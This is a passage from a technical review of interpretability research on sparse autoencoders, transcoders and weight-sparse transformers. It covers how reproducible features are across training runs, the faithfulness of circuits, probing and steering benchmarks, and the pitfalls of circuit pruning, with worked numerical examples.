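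The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable directions fill 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or at least 450. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would on average capture 59% of the variance of any set of directions, so only agreement beyond that level supports the explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

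Agreement between runs can help distinguish a trained network from a random one, which ratings often fail to do. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many still had high description scores. Stable latents can still be wrong. In the earlier example with "snake", absorption lowers the loss, so training favors leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive on the same words in every run.

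### Making SAEs agree

Some SAE types agree more than others. Gerasimov and colleagues report these figures for the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The first two SAEs explain about the same share of the variance. The one with the L1 penalty is more stable but needs almost three times as many active latents.

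Longer training also reduces the unstable share, but for the TopK SAEs it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The share varies a lot between models and dictionary sizes. It was 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, while in one layer of Pythia-160M it rose from 6% with 16,384 latents to 47% with 65,536.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs from separate runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but the extra training made some latents less reproducible again. This suggests that directions that don't recur across runs can still be useful for reconstruction.

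The next table shows how agreement between runs changed as Nelson and colleagues added, one after another, their three modifications to a TopK SAE. "Directions" is the average similarity of matched directions. "Active" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active |
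|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| and negative activations | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| and a penalty on overlaps | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| and a five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

With 40 latents active in each run, a score of 0.398 means that two runs share about 23 of them, and 0.631 means about 31. On artificial data, the full set of changes makes two runs almost identical. On Pythia, it gives the lowest reconstruction error, but the runs agree slightly less than with plain TopK. Allowing negative activations, the simplest change, produces the most agreement between runs there. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining problem is that training doesn't reliably reach the best solution.

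These differences also complicate comparisons between SAE types. Barez and colleagues warn that if the gap between two types is smaller than the gap between two runs of the same type, it may have nothing to do with the design. They recommend reporting stability across seeds along with reconstruction error.

### Two sparse networks

The corresponding test for sparse training would be to train two sparse networks from different seeds and check whether their neurons respond to the same things. A search turned up no experiment that does this by matching neurons one by one.

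The closest work is *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, which trains transformers with 416 million parameters to predict steps in simple proofs. It uses three seeds at each of five levels of weight sparsity, from dense to 90% zeros, but mainly compares a dense network with one whose weights are 75% zeros.

The researchers extracted circuits from each network and grouped their connections by properties such as layer and type of component. They then took the top ten groups from each network and divided the number that the two networks shared by the number that appeared in either. The result was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance. For attention heads the figure was 0.666, but many heads had tied scores, and the ties were broken by the heads' order in the network. When the researchers broke the ties at random instead, the figure fell to 0.028.

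An appendix extends the comparison to pairs of seeds. But comparing circuits this way doesn't show whether two networks have learned the same features. The groups of connections are too coarse to show what any neuron responds to, and you can't tell much about a head's role from its position, because two networks could have the same heads in a different order. Some of the disagreement may also come from how the circuits are extracted, since separate pruning runs on one sparse model can give different circuits.

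If someone ran the missing test, disagreement between sparse networks would mean something different than disagreement between SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same activations describe the same network, so if they disagree, at least one is incomplete or the network allows more than one description. With sparse training, the networks themselves can have different features. For example, one might have a neuron for an open single quote and another for an open double quote, while the other network has a neuron for any open quote and another for the quote's type. Both could close a string correctly, and each list of features would be right for its own network.

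Low agreement between retrained sparse networks would show that features depend on the training run, so people would have to interpret every new network from scratch. A sparse network's neurons could still be the right units for explaining it. High agreement would be more impressive than agreement between SAEs, because the networks were free to differ.

For this test, researchers would have to match neurons by their activity on the same text, because directions in two separately trained networks aren't comparable. In the parity bottleneck, for example, the directions are fixed in advance, so two runs would have identical directions even if every feature had acquired a different meaning. The test should also include pairs of dense networks, since some of their neurons may match, and only agreement beyond that level would be a benefit of sparse training.

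## What happens when the units are removed or changed

Researchers have to change a unit and measure the effect on the output to learn whether the network's computation depends on it. Two training runs can produce the same unit even if the network never uses it, and a unit can get a high rating just because it tracks the text.

### Replacing activations with their reconstruction

The simplest intervention with an SAE is to replace the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction of it and then run the rest of the network. As described earlier, doing this in GPT-4 made its predictions much worse.

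Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, saw similar damage in Pythia-70M, a far smaller model. They fitted SAEs to the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. The SAEs left only 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained, but deleting the unexplained part from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

One reason may be that variance is a squared quantity. If 10% of it is missing, the missing vector is still about √0.1 = 0.32 times as long as the activation vector's usual distance from its average. Deleting the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm, presumably because the residual stream still carried everything that earlier components had added. The network relies on the missing part, whatever it consists of, so these latents are not a complete set.

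### Circuits built from latents

Marks and colleagues therefore keep the error. They write each activation vector as the sum of its active latents' directions, a constant, and an error vector. Because this sum is exact, the network computes what it did before. Researchers can then change one latent without changing the rest of the sum.

The main test is subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". The measure *m* is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A latent's effect is the change in *m* when the model runs on "The teacher" with that latent set to the value it has on "The teachers".

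Doing this separately for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects. The fastest estimate multiplies the change in the latent by the slope of *m*, which a single backward pass gives for all latents. This estimate can be wrong where the network is nonlinear. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(a − 1), where *a* is the latent's activation, and *a* is 0 on the first sentence and 3 on the second. The true effect on the neuron is 2, but the slope at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. Averaging the slope over ten points between the two values gives 0.7, and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, which is close to the true effect. Marks and colleagues use this second method because the first underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

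The latents and errors with the largest effects form the circuit. To test it, they fix everything outside the circuit at its average value and compute

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that they fix every node at its average. If *m* is 3 for the whole model, 0.5 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.6.

Fewer than 100 nodes in the latent circuit accounted for most of the model's performance on these tasks, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Ablating a few nodes in the latent circuit destroyed the performance, but doing the same damage in the neuron circuit required ablating hundreds of neurons.

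The comparison somewhat favours the latents, because an error vector counts as one node even though it has as many dimensions as the activation vector. Marks and colleagues also count coordinates of the residual stream as neurons, which makes the neurons a weaker baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) is more favourable to neurons.

A circuit small enough for people to read also explains less of the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues labelled a circuit of 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the inserted clause ends and carry the subject's number across it. The algorithm is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21. In their paper on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues say that explaining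 behaviour with such circuits takes thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

Latents can still be useful for editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then looked through the latents in the classifier's circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. The table gives results on balanced data, where the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender would match gender half the time.

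| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Latents ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The ablated latents together carried most of the gender signal that the classifier used. This is causal evidence about the latents as a group. Ablating another set of directions that spans the same subspace might have worked as well.

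### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built larger circuits from transcoders. They replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and traced one prompt at a time through the resulting "replacement model" to produce attribution graphs. *circuit-tracer*, a public program for drawing these graphs, computes the direct effect of every active latent, error node and input token on each later latent and on the output. A user can then set a latent to a chosen value and check whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

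That check matters because the transcoder may not work the way the MLP does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "partially" reveal how a model reached its output. The method has still spread quickly. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

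Gao and colleagues write that attribution graphs work on production models but don't fully explain why an attention head attends where it does. They add that many of the fixed connection strengths between latents are noisy, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt, even though transcoders were supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Detecting a known concept

If latents matched the concepts a network works with, they should make good detectors, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. Most of their results are for Gemma 2 9B.

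The researchers ran the model on each text and recorded the activation vector at the last token. For the SAE detector, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this detector with five standard methods applied to the raw vector, including logistic regression. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

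Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE detectors help someone who has to choose a method in advance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on separate validation data, once with SAE detectors among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on the test data. They chose on validation data because picking the best of many SAE detectors by test score would reward luck. With plenty of examples, an SAE detector won validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE detectors among the options slightly lowered the average test score. A weaker method sometimes wins validation by chance, so adding it to the options can make the final choice worse.

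They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one answer as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half of the training labels. The SAE detectors brought no meaningful improvement at any setting. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, the detectors often did worse than logistic regression.

One of those eight tasks was to spot the phrase "living room". The eight latents chosen for it included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the score on the shifted texts by 0.024, so irrelevant latents explain part of the failure.

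With many labels, an SAE detector is unlikely to beat logistic regression, which can use any direction in the activation space. The SAE detector can use only a few latents and has already lost whatever the reconstruction leaves out. With few labels, a good dictionary should help, because choosing from a list of meaningful directions is easier than finding one from scratch. The failure with few labels is therefore more informative. It suggests that many of these concepts have no latent of their own, or only an unreliable one, as we would expect from feature absorption, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the latents.

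Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Simple linear probes did better than SAEs and needed little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team deprioritized fundamental SAE research for the time being, although Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later the same year.

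*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes from the 113 tasks that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness, which agrees with what Korznikov and colleagues found on artificial data. It also reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong simple method to compare with.

### Steering with a latent

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation vector while the model writes, and see whether the text moves towards the latent's concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with other ways of controlling two Gemma 2 models. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents.

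For every steered response, a language model gave a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well the response included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 1, 2 and 2 combine to 1.5, but any zero makes the combined score zero. Forcing the word "bridge" into every sentence therefore scores zero if the text stops making sense. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using five instructions and scored it on five others.

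Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by finetuning, which continues training the model on examples. SAEs did worse than even difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation vector of ordinary responses from that of responses containing the concept, and steers with the result. Difference-in-means also detected concepts better than SAEs did. It needs labelled examples, but Wu and colleagues used only 144 per concept. Half of these contained the concept, and a language model wrote that half.

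The SAE's score depends on both the latent and its description. If a label based on the latent's strongest activations is wrong, steering with that latent will seem to fail even when it has a consistent effect. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes less compute than full finetuning. They call this a partial rebuttal. It shows that the dictionaries contained better steering directions than the first test had found, but finding them took supervision, and SAEs were supposed to have the advantage of not needing labels.

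A latent can also have an accurate description and still be useless for steering, because the description covers when the latent is active, while steering depends on how later layers use it. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely interpretability and steering performance are related. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE types and six sparsity levels, then scored each SAE for interpretability with *SAEBench* and for steering with *AxBench*.

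Kendall's τ compares the SAEs in pairs. It is 1 if the SAE with the higher rating always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the higher-rated SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at about 50 active latents, and there was no clear link at 160 or more.

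To find latents that steer well, Wang and colleagues then amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing latents by this measure improved steering scores by an average of 53% over the best earlier method that selects latents by their effect on the output. Among the chosen latents, ratings and steering were no longer linked.

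That is partly to be expected, because once every SAE is represented by its strongest steering latents, the SAEs differ less in steering and a weak correlation easily disappears. The first result is harder to dismiss. An SAE's rating is a weak guide to whether its latents will change the model's behaviour as their descriptions suggest.

### Latents that predict a behaviour without causing it

The gap matters most when researchers name latents after complex behaviour. Researchers often find a "reasoning" latent by looking for one that is much more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such latents in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They took a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent, such as "wait", and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations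 of model, layer and data set, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents.

The remaining candidate latents failed a different test. A language model wrote text that contained no reasoning but still activated them, and paraphrased real reasoning so that they no longer activated. None met the researchers' strict definition of a reasoning feature. In a small experiment, steering with such latents hardly changed benchmark results.

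Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE would detect the cue word rather than the reasoning. The L1 penalty lowers every activation by λ/2, as shown earlier, and sets those below that amount to zero. If λ is 0.4, a cue word with strength 1 along a single direction keeps an activation of 0.8. Suppose the reasoning also has strength 1, but is spread evenly over 100 directions at right angles, because there are many ways to phrase and order an argument. Its strength along each direction is then 0.1, and the penalty removes all of it, even if the dictionary contains all 100 directions. The model is a simplification, but it would explain why a search for reasoning features finds ones that respond to words like "wait".

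Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for latents that cause wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Latents from Gemma Scope 2 predicted when two Gemma 3 models would be wrong. Many of them tracked the layout of the question or the letter of the correct answer, so the researchers filtered these out. They then intervened on the remaining latents one at a time, setting each to zero, setting it to its average, or raising it.

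The interventions shifted the model's preference between the right answer and the strongest wrong one more than changes to random active latents did. But they rarely corrected a wrong answer, and the same intervention could help or hurt depending on the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers. A latent that activates when the model is uncertain will predict errors well, but switching it off doesn't give the model the information it lacks.

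### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that most of the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong tasks. Probing and steering start with a concept someone has already named, and that person can usually collect examples of it and train a simple detector. An SAE can find concepts that nobody has thought to look for, such as one that biases a model's decisions or one that predicts a patient's health.

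This is a fair defence of the tool. The gender experiment partly supports it, because the person needed no examples that separated gender from profession and didn't have to know the unwanted signal in advance. But Kantamneni and colleagues also tried uses close to discovery, such as finding misleading correlations and mislabelled examples, and got similar results with simple methods. Under this defence, SAEs also don't have to find a true feature basis. A list of suggestions can be useful even if it is incomplete and differs in every training run, provided that someone tests each suggestion.

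### Pruning a weight-sparse model to a circuit

In a weight-sparse model, the units are the network's own neurons and channels, so there is no reconstruction error to account for. Researchers do have to find which units perform a given task. To do this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in Python code, each with two possible answers. In one, the model must choose whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

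A node in these circuits is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one coordinate at a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Pruning freezes the model's weights and gives every node an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node works normally. If it is negative, the node is fixed at its average value over the training text.

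Training then adjusts these numbers to lower the sum of the task loss and a penalty on the number of nodes kept. As with JumpReLU's thresholds, switching a node on or off is a step with no slope for training to follow, so the procedure treats the step as a smooth curve. After training, the procedure searches for the number of nodes at which the task loss equals a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

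Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. At the same target loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. These circuits were sufficient for the tasks tested when everything else in the model was held at its average. When the researchers instead removed the circuit's nodes and left everything else in place, the sparse model's performance on the tasks collapsed.

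The size of the gap depends partly on how circuit size is measured, and Gao and colleagues mainly count edges. Ten nodes that take input from ten others have about 100 edges in a dense model, where almost every weight is nonzero, but only a few in a model where one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The sparse model would therefore keep some of its advantage even if both models used the same number of nodes.

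### How one circuit closes a quotation

Gao and colleagues chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each, working out by hand what the circuit does. The smallest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, matching the mark that opened it.

Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One is a detector that is positive for either kind of mark. The other is a classifier that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

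A later attention head copies this information to the end of the string. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a query from the current token by a key from the earlier one. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 and copies a value from each token in proportion to its share. In this head, the query is nearly constant, the key is the detector, and the value is the classifier.

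To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening mark's share is then e⁵/(e⁵ + 20) = 0.88. If the classifier is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.88 when the opening mark is double and −0.88 when it is single. A positive output raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative output raises the probability of a single mark.

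The description is short enough to check part by part. For example, fixing the query at a constant raised the model's loss on all its training text by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so the query is nearly constant.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also found that some of its nodes, but not all, have a single meaning throughout the training text.

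### How one circuit counts brackets, and where it fails

A second circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. Each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head then spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, so its output is the detector's average activation, or the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. A second head promotes the double bracket when this average is above a certain level and outputs almost nothing otherwise.

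An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. The invented numbers below show this effect with a decision level of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket, wrong |
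| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two brackets, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then found them in the unpruned model. On long lists, the errors closely followed the size of the averaged signal. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. They may also use an average, but the mistake could have another cause.

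This is some of the best evidence for any of the units discussed so far, because an explanation based on one set of inputs correctly predicted surprising errors on another set in the unmodified model.

The circuit is more complicated than its diagram. It uses 6 channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description omits a further 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. To get a clean version, the researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two nodes to compensate. One removed part was a second attention layer that amplified the averaged signal. Replacing its contribution with a multiple of the first layer's signal raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it, so the layer was mostly redundant. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling, if used freely, could hide superposition.

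### Whether the pruned circuit is the model's own

The bracket prediction succeeded in the unpruned model, but the 16-fold result comes from pruned models. Drori, who trained the sparse and dense story models mentioned earlier, repeated the work in 2026 and found that pruning can produce a small, readable circuit that the original model doesn't use.

Much of the original result held up when Drori measured circuits in nodes instead of edges, so the advantage of sparse models does not come only from counting edges. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

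Drori then pruned a model for a nonsensical task. The prompts had the form "when Rita went home", which a model would normally continue with "she". Drori made "when" the correct next word after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Nothing in the training text would teach a model this rule, but about 30 nodes were enough to follow it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10.

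Pruning can do this because it is selective. Suppose that, after a man's name, one node raises the score of "is" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. The two effects cancel, so the complete model does not favor "is". If pruning keeps the first node and holds the second constant, the resulting circuit strongly favors "is".

Normalisation makes this easier because the network rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the final output. A push of 0.1 towards the right answer is 1% of a vector of length 10, but about 20% if pruning shrinks the rest of the vector to a length of 0.5. When Drori held the scaling factors at their values in the original model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

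Nodes also changed roles after pruning. One node in a pruned circuit looked like a question detector because it was negative for questions and near zero for other sentences, but in the original model, its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. In another case, an attention head in the original model attended strongly to a person's name, while the pruned version attended to every token equally. The pruned circuit still worked because the values it kept were near zero everywhere except on names. A person reading the pruned circuit would have missed how the original head finds the name.

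The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori pruned the model using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. On such prompts, two rules give the right answer, one matching the pronoun to the first name and the other choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The rules disagree on "when Leo was at the store, Peter urged", where the first gives "him" and the second gives "her".

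The complete model was right on 81% of such same-gender prompts, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits used the wrong rule and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. The runs all pruned the same model, so the differences between the circuits come from the pruning.

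Some of this may be due to Drori's settings. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, though with circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Holding the scaling factors fixed made circuits generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

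Drori states explicitly that the results are evidence of a problem with the pruning method and give little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. Gao and colleagues pruned both kinds of model in the same way, so their 16-fold figure shows that small working circuits are easier to extract from sparse models. It doesn't settle whether the mechanisms those models actually use are 16 times smaller.

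Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test proposed in 2022 that has two requirements. First, if two values of a node mean the same thing according to the explanation, swapping one for the other should make no difference. In the quotation circuit, for instance, the classifier's value from one double-quoted string should work equally well in another. Second, if a node is irrelevant according to the explanation, the circuit should keep working when that node takes any value it has on ordinary text. Some of their circuits meet the first requirement and others don't. Fixing a node at its average is an easier test than the second requirement, which they found much harder to meet in full. They defend using averages by arguing that unnatural values should usually harm a circuit rather than help it, but the nonsense task shows that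 a search over many nodes can find exceptions.

One proposed remedy is to remove random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or the subsets that do the most damage, instead of removing them all at once. A circuit that depends on a chance cancellation would then fail as soon as one of the removed nodes was restored. Drori suggests first agreeing on a good measure of faithfulness, then changing the pruning to satisfy it, and finally checking whether sparse models still have the smaller circuits.

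## Direct comparisons and combinations of the two routes

Most of the evidence so far comes from testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on dense networks or sparse training by itself, so it can't show which method separates features better. Researchers can compare the two directly by training a sparse network and a dense one, fitting an SAE to the dense one, and running the same tests on the sparse network's units and the SAE's units.

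In a fair comparison, the two networks should have the same loss, as in the test suggested earlier for artificial data. Both methods should also have the same number of units, because with more units, a few are more likely to match a concept by luck, as some random directions did in *SAE-Audit*. The number of active units per input should match too, since using more of them makes reconstruction easier but the result harder to interpret. Finally, both methods should use about the same amount of computation.

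Sparse and dense networks of the same size are hard to match on both loss and training computation, because the sparse one needs more computation to reach the same loss. Researchers could try to match both by training a smaller dense network for longer, but its activation vectors would then have fewer dimensions than the sparse network's.

### A parity model against a dense model with SAEs

Mack and colleagues, who designed the parity bottleneck, trained a sparse and a dense model at each of two sizes, 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They matched the losses within each pair to about 1% and used the larger pair for most of the interpretability tests.

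| | Parity model | Dense model with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text | 2.842 | 2.828 |
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 3 billion |
| Active units per token | 48 | 48 |
| Extra training losses | two | none |

Models with equal loss can still differ in ability. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the parity model was right 26.4% of the time and the dense model 29.3%. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, the parity model scored slightly higher, at 37.6% against 37.0%.

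The two extra losses matter more. One rewards features whose strength varies a lot between the tokens on which they are active, and Mack and colleagues use it because it improved sparse probing in pilot experiments. The other is a reconstruction error like an SAE's, which they use because it improved description scores. So the model they tested did not learn its features from next-token prediction alone, and they had adjusted its training to improve results on two of the tests.

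In sparse probing for labelled concepts, the parity model scored 0.802, a TopK SAE 0.786 and a Matryoshka SAE 0.769. These gaps are small and may depend on the setting, since Matryoshka SAEs came last here but were close to the best at sparse probing in *SAEBench*'s experiments.

The SAEs did better on the description test, where TopK scored 0.859 and Matryoshka 0.891, compared with 0.796 for the parity model. A rater who always answers "no" can score about 0.71 on this test. The Matryoshka SAE scored 0.18 above that level, more than twice the parity model's margin of 0.08.

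Mack and colleagues also report almost no feature absorption in the parity model, less than in either SAE. Part of this may follow from the design, because absorption turns the direction of an SAE's "snake" latent towards "starts with S", and a parity feature's direction can't turn. The network could still leave the general feature off for "snake" and have the MLP learn that the "snake" feature implies an initial S. A test that checks the specific feature's direction for the general feature would miss this.

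The parity model scored well below both SAEs on two other tests of whether researchers can remove or change one concept without disturbing others. Mack and colleagues give these results little weight because *SAEBench* advises against using such tests on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, where noise is large compared with the effect.

### Flipping an answer by editing a few units

Mack and colleagues rely more on a different intervention test, following a 2024 protocol by Makelov and others. It uses pairs of prompts after which the model tends to predict different pronouns, such as "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that". The researchers encode the activation vectors at the last token of both prompts. They then edit the units of the first vector one at a time, each time choosing the edit that brings the vector closest to the second, and put the result back into the network.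 After one, two or four edits, they check whether the model's prediction has switched to the other pronoun.

In the second task, the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. In the third, it has to complete the year a war ended so that it is later than the year the war began. On all three tasks, the parity model needed fewer edits than four types of SAE. The gap was smallest on the two-person task, which depends mainly on attention, while the bottleneck affects only the MLPs.

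However, an edit can change more in the parity model than in an SAE. Suppose the first prompt activates a "female" unit at strength 2 and the second activates a "male" unit at strength 2. In the parity model, one edit can replace the first unit and its strength with the second unit and its strength. An SAE needs two edits, one to switch off "female" and one to switch on "male". Two edits in the parity model can therefore change as much as four in an SAE.

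The choice of layer may also have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. For each model and each of the two MLP-based tasks, the researchers chose the MLP that most affected the answer when they swapped its output at *every* token. This was in layer 1 of the dense model for both the pronoun and the year task, and in layers 6 and 10 of the parity model. But the edits that followed changed only the *last* token. In layer 1 of the dense model, much of the information about "nurse" may still be at the word "nurse", where these edits can't reach it. A useful control would replace the dense model's whole vector at the last token with the one from the other prompt. If even this rarely changes the answer, no SAE could have done well.

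The year task also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs per run, because the models often got the original prompt wrong. With 20 pairs and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate would typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

### Steering at one layer or at all of them

To test steering, Mack and colleagues chose 100 broad concepts, such as religion and war. They ran each model on texts with and without each concept and kept the units whose average activation rose most when the concept was present. They then strengthened these units while the model continued 30 opening passages from news articles. GPT-4o-mini gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for fluency and one for how far it had moved towards the concept.

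The highest average concept score was about 0.23 for the parity model and 0.18 for the dense model with an SAE. Both are low, since the judge's instructions define 0.5 as very subtle hints of the concept. The models differed more clearly in fluency, which fell more slowly in the parity model as steering became stronger. Mack and colleagues suggest that later bottlenecks remove unnatural parts of the steering change, because only the strongest features pass through.

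They steered the parity model at every layer and the SAE's model only at layer 12, because early experiments showed that each worked best that way. This is a reasonable way to test which system is easier to steer, but it doesn't show that an individual parity feature is a better steering direction than an individual latent. *AxBench* found that SAEs steered worse than simple methods, so an SAE is a weak baseline for steering.

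Overall, the parity features seem about as good as SAE latents for detecting concepts, harder to describe, and possibly easier to use for changing the model's behaviour. The designers ran these tests themselves, with one training run per version. Their sparse model was also trained on almost seven times as much text as the dense one, which gave it more chance to learn rare features. Fitting SAEs to a dense model trained on all 20 billion tokens would help show how much of the difference comes from the bottleneck, although that model would have a lower loss.

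### What fixed directions can and can't settle

People fix a parity model's directions before training, so all the information about a feature is in when it is active and how the MLP responds. The directions can be arbitrary because the model learns with them in place. This differs from the control in the section on ratings, in which an SAE with nearly random directions still rated well. That result counted against the ratings because the language model had developed its own features without regard to the SAE's directions.

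The network still has to fit what it learns into this scheme. It could spread one concept over several directions or use one direction for two concepts. The second happens routinely, since a feature's positive and negative values usually represent unrelated concepts.

If a feature represents one concept with positive values and another with negative values, the two cancel when they occur together with equal strength, and the feature's value is zero. Counting the two signs as separate units makes each easier to describe and doubles the number of units available to a probe. But in the network both signs lie along the same direction, so an MLP weight that raises a neuron's input for one concept lowers it for the other.

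The MLP also receives the sum of the active directions rather than a list of features. As in the pentagon, different lists could produce the same sum, though nearly perpendicular directions make this much less likely. The design guarantees that everything the MLP receives comes from the 48 listed features, but not that the MLP processes them separately.

### Fitting an autoencoder to a sparse network

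Researchers can also combine the methods by fitting an SAE to a network that was sparse from the start. If sparse training reduces superposition, the features should be easier for the SAE to separate.

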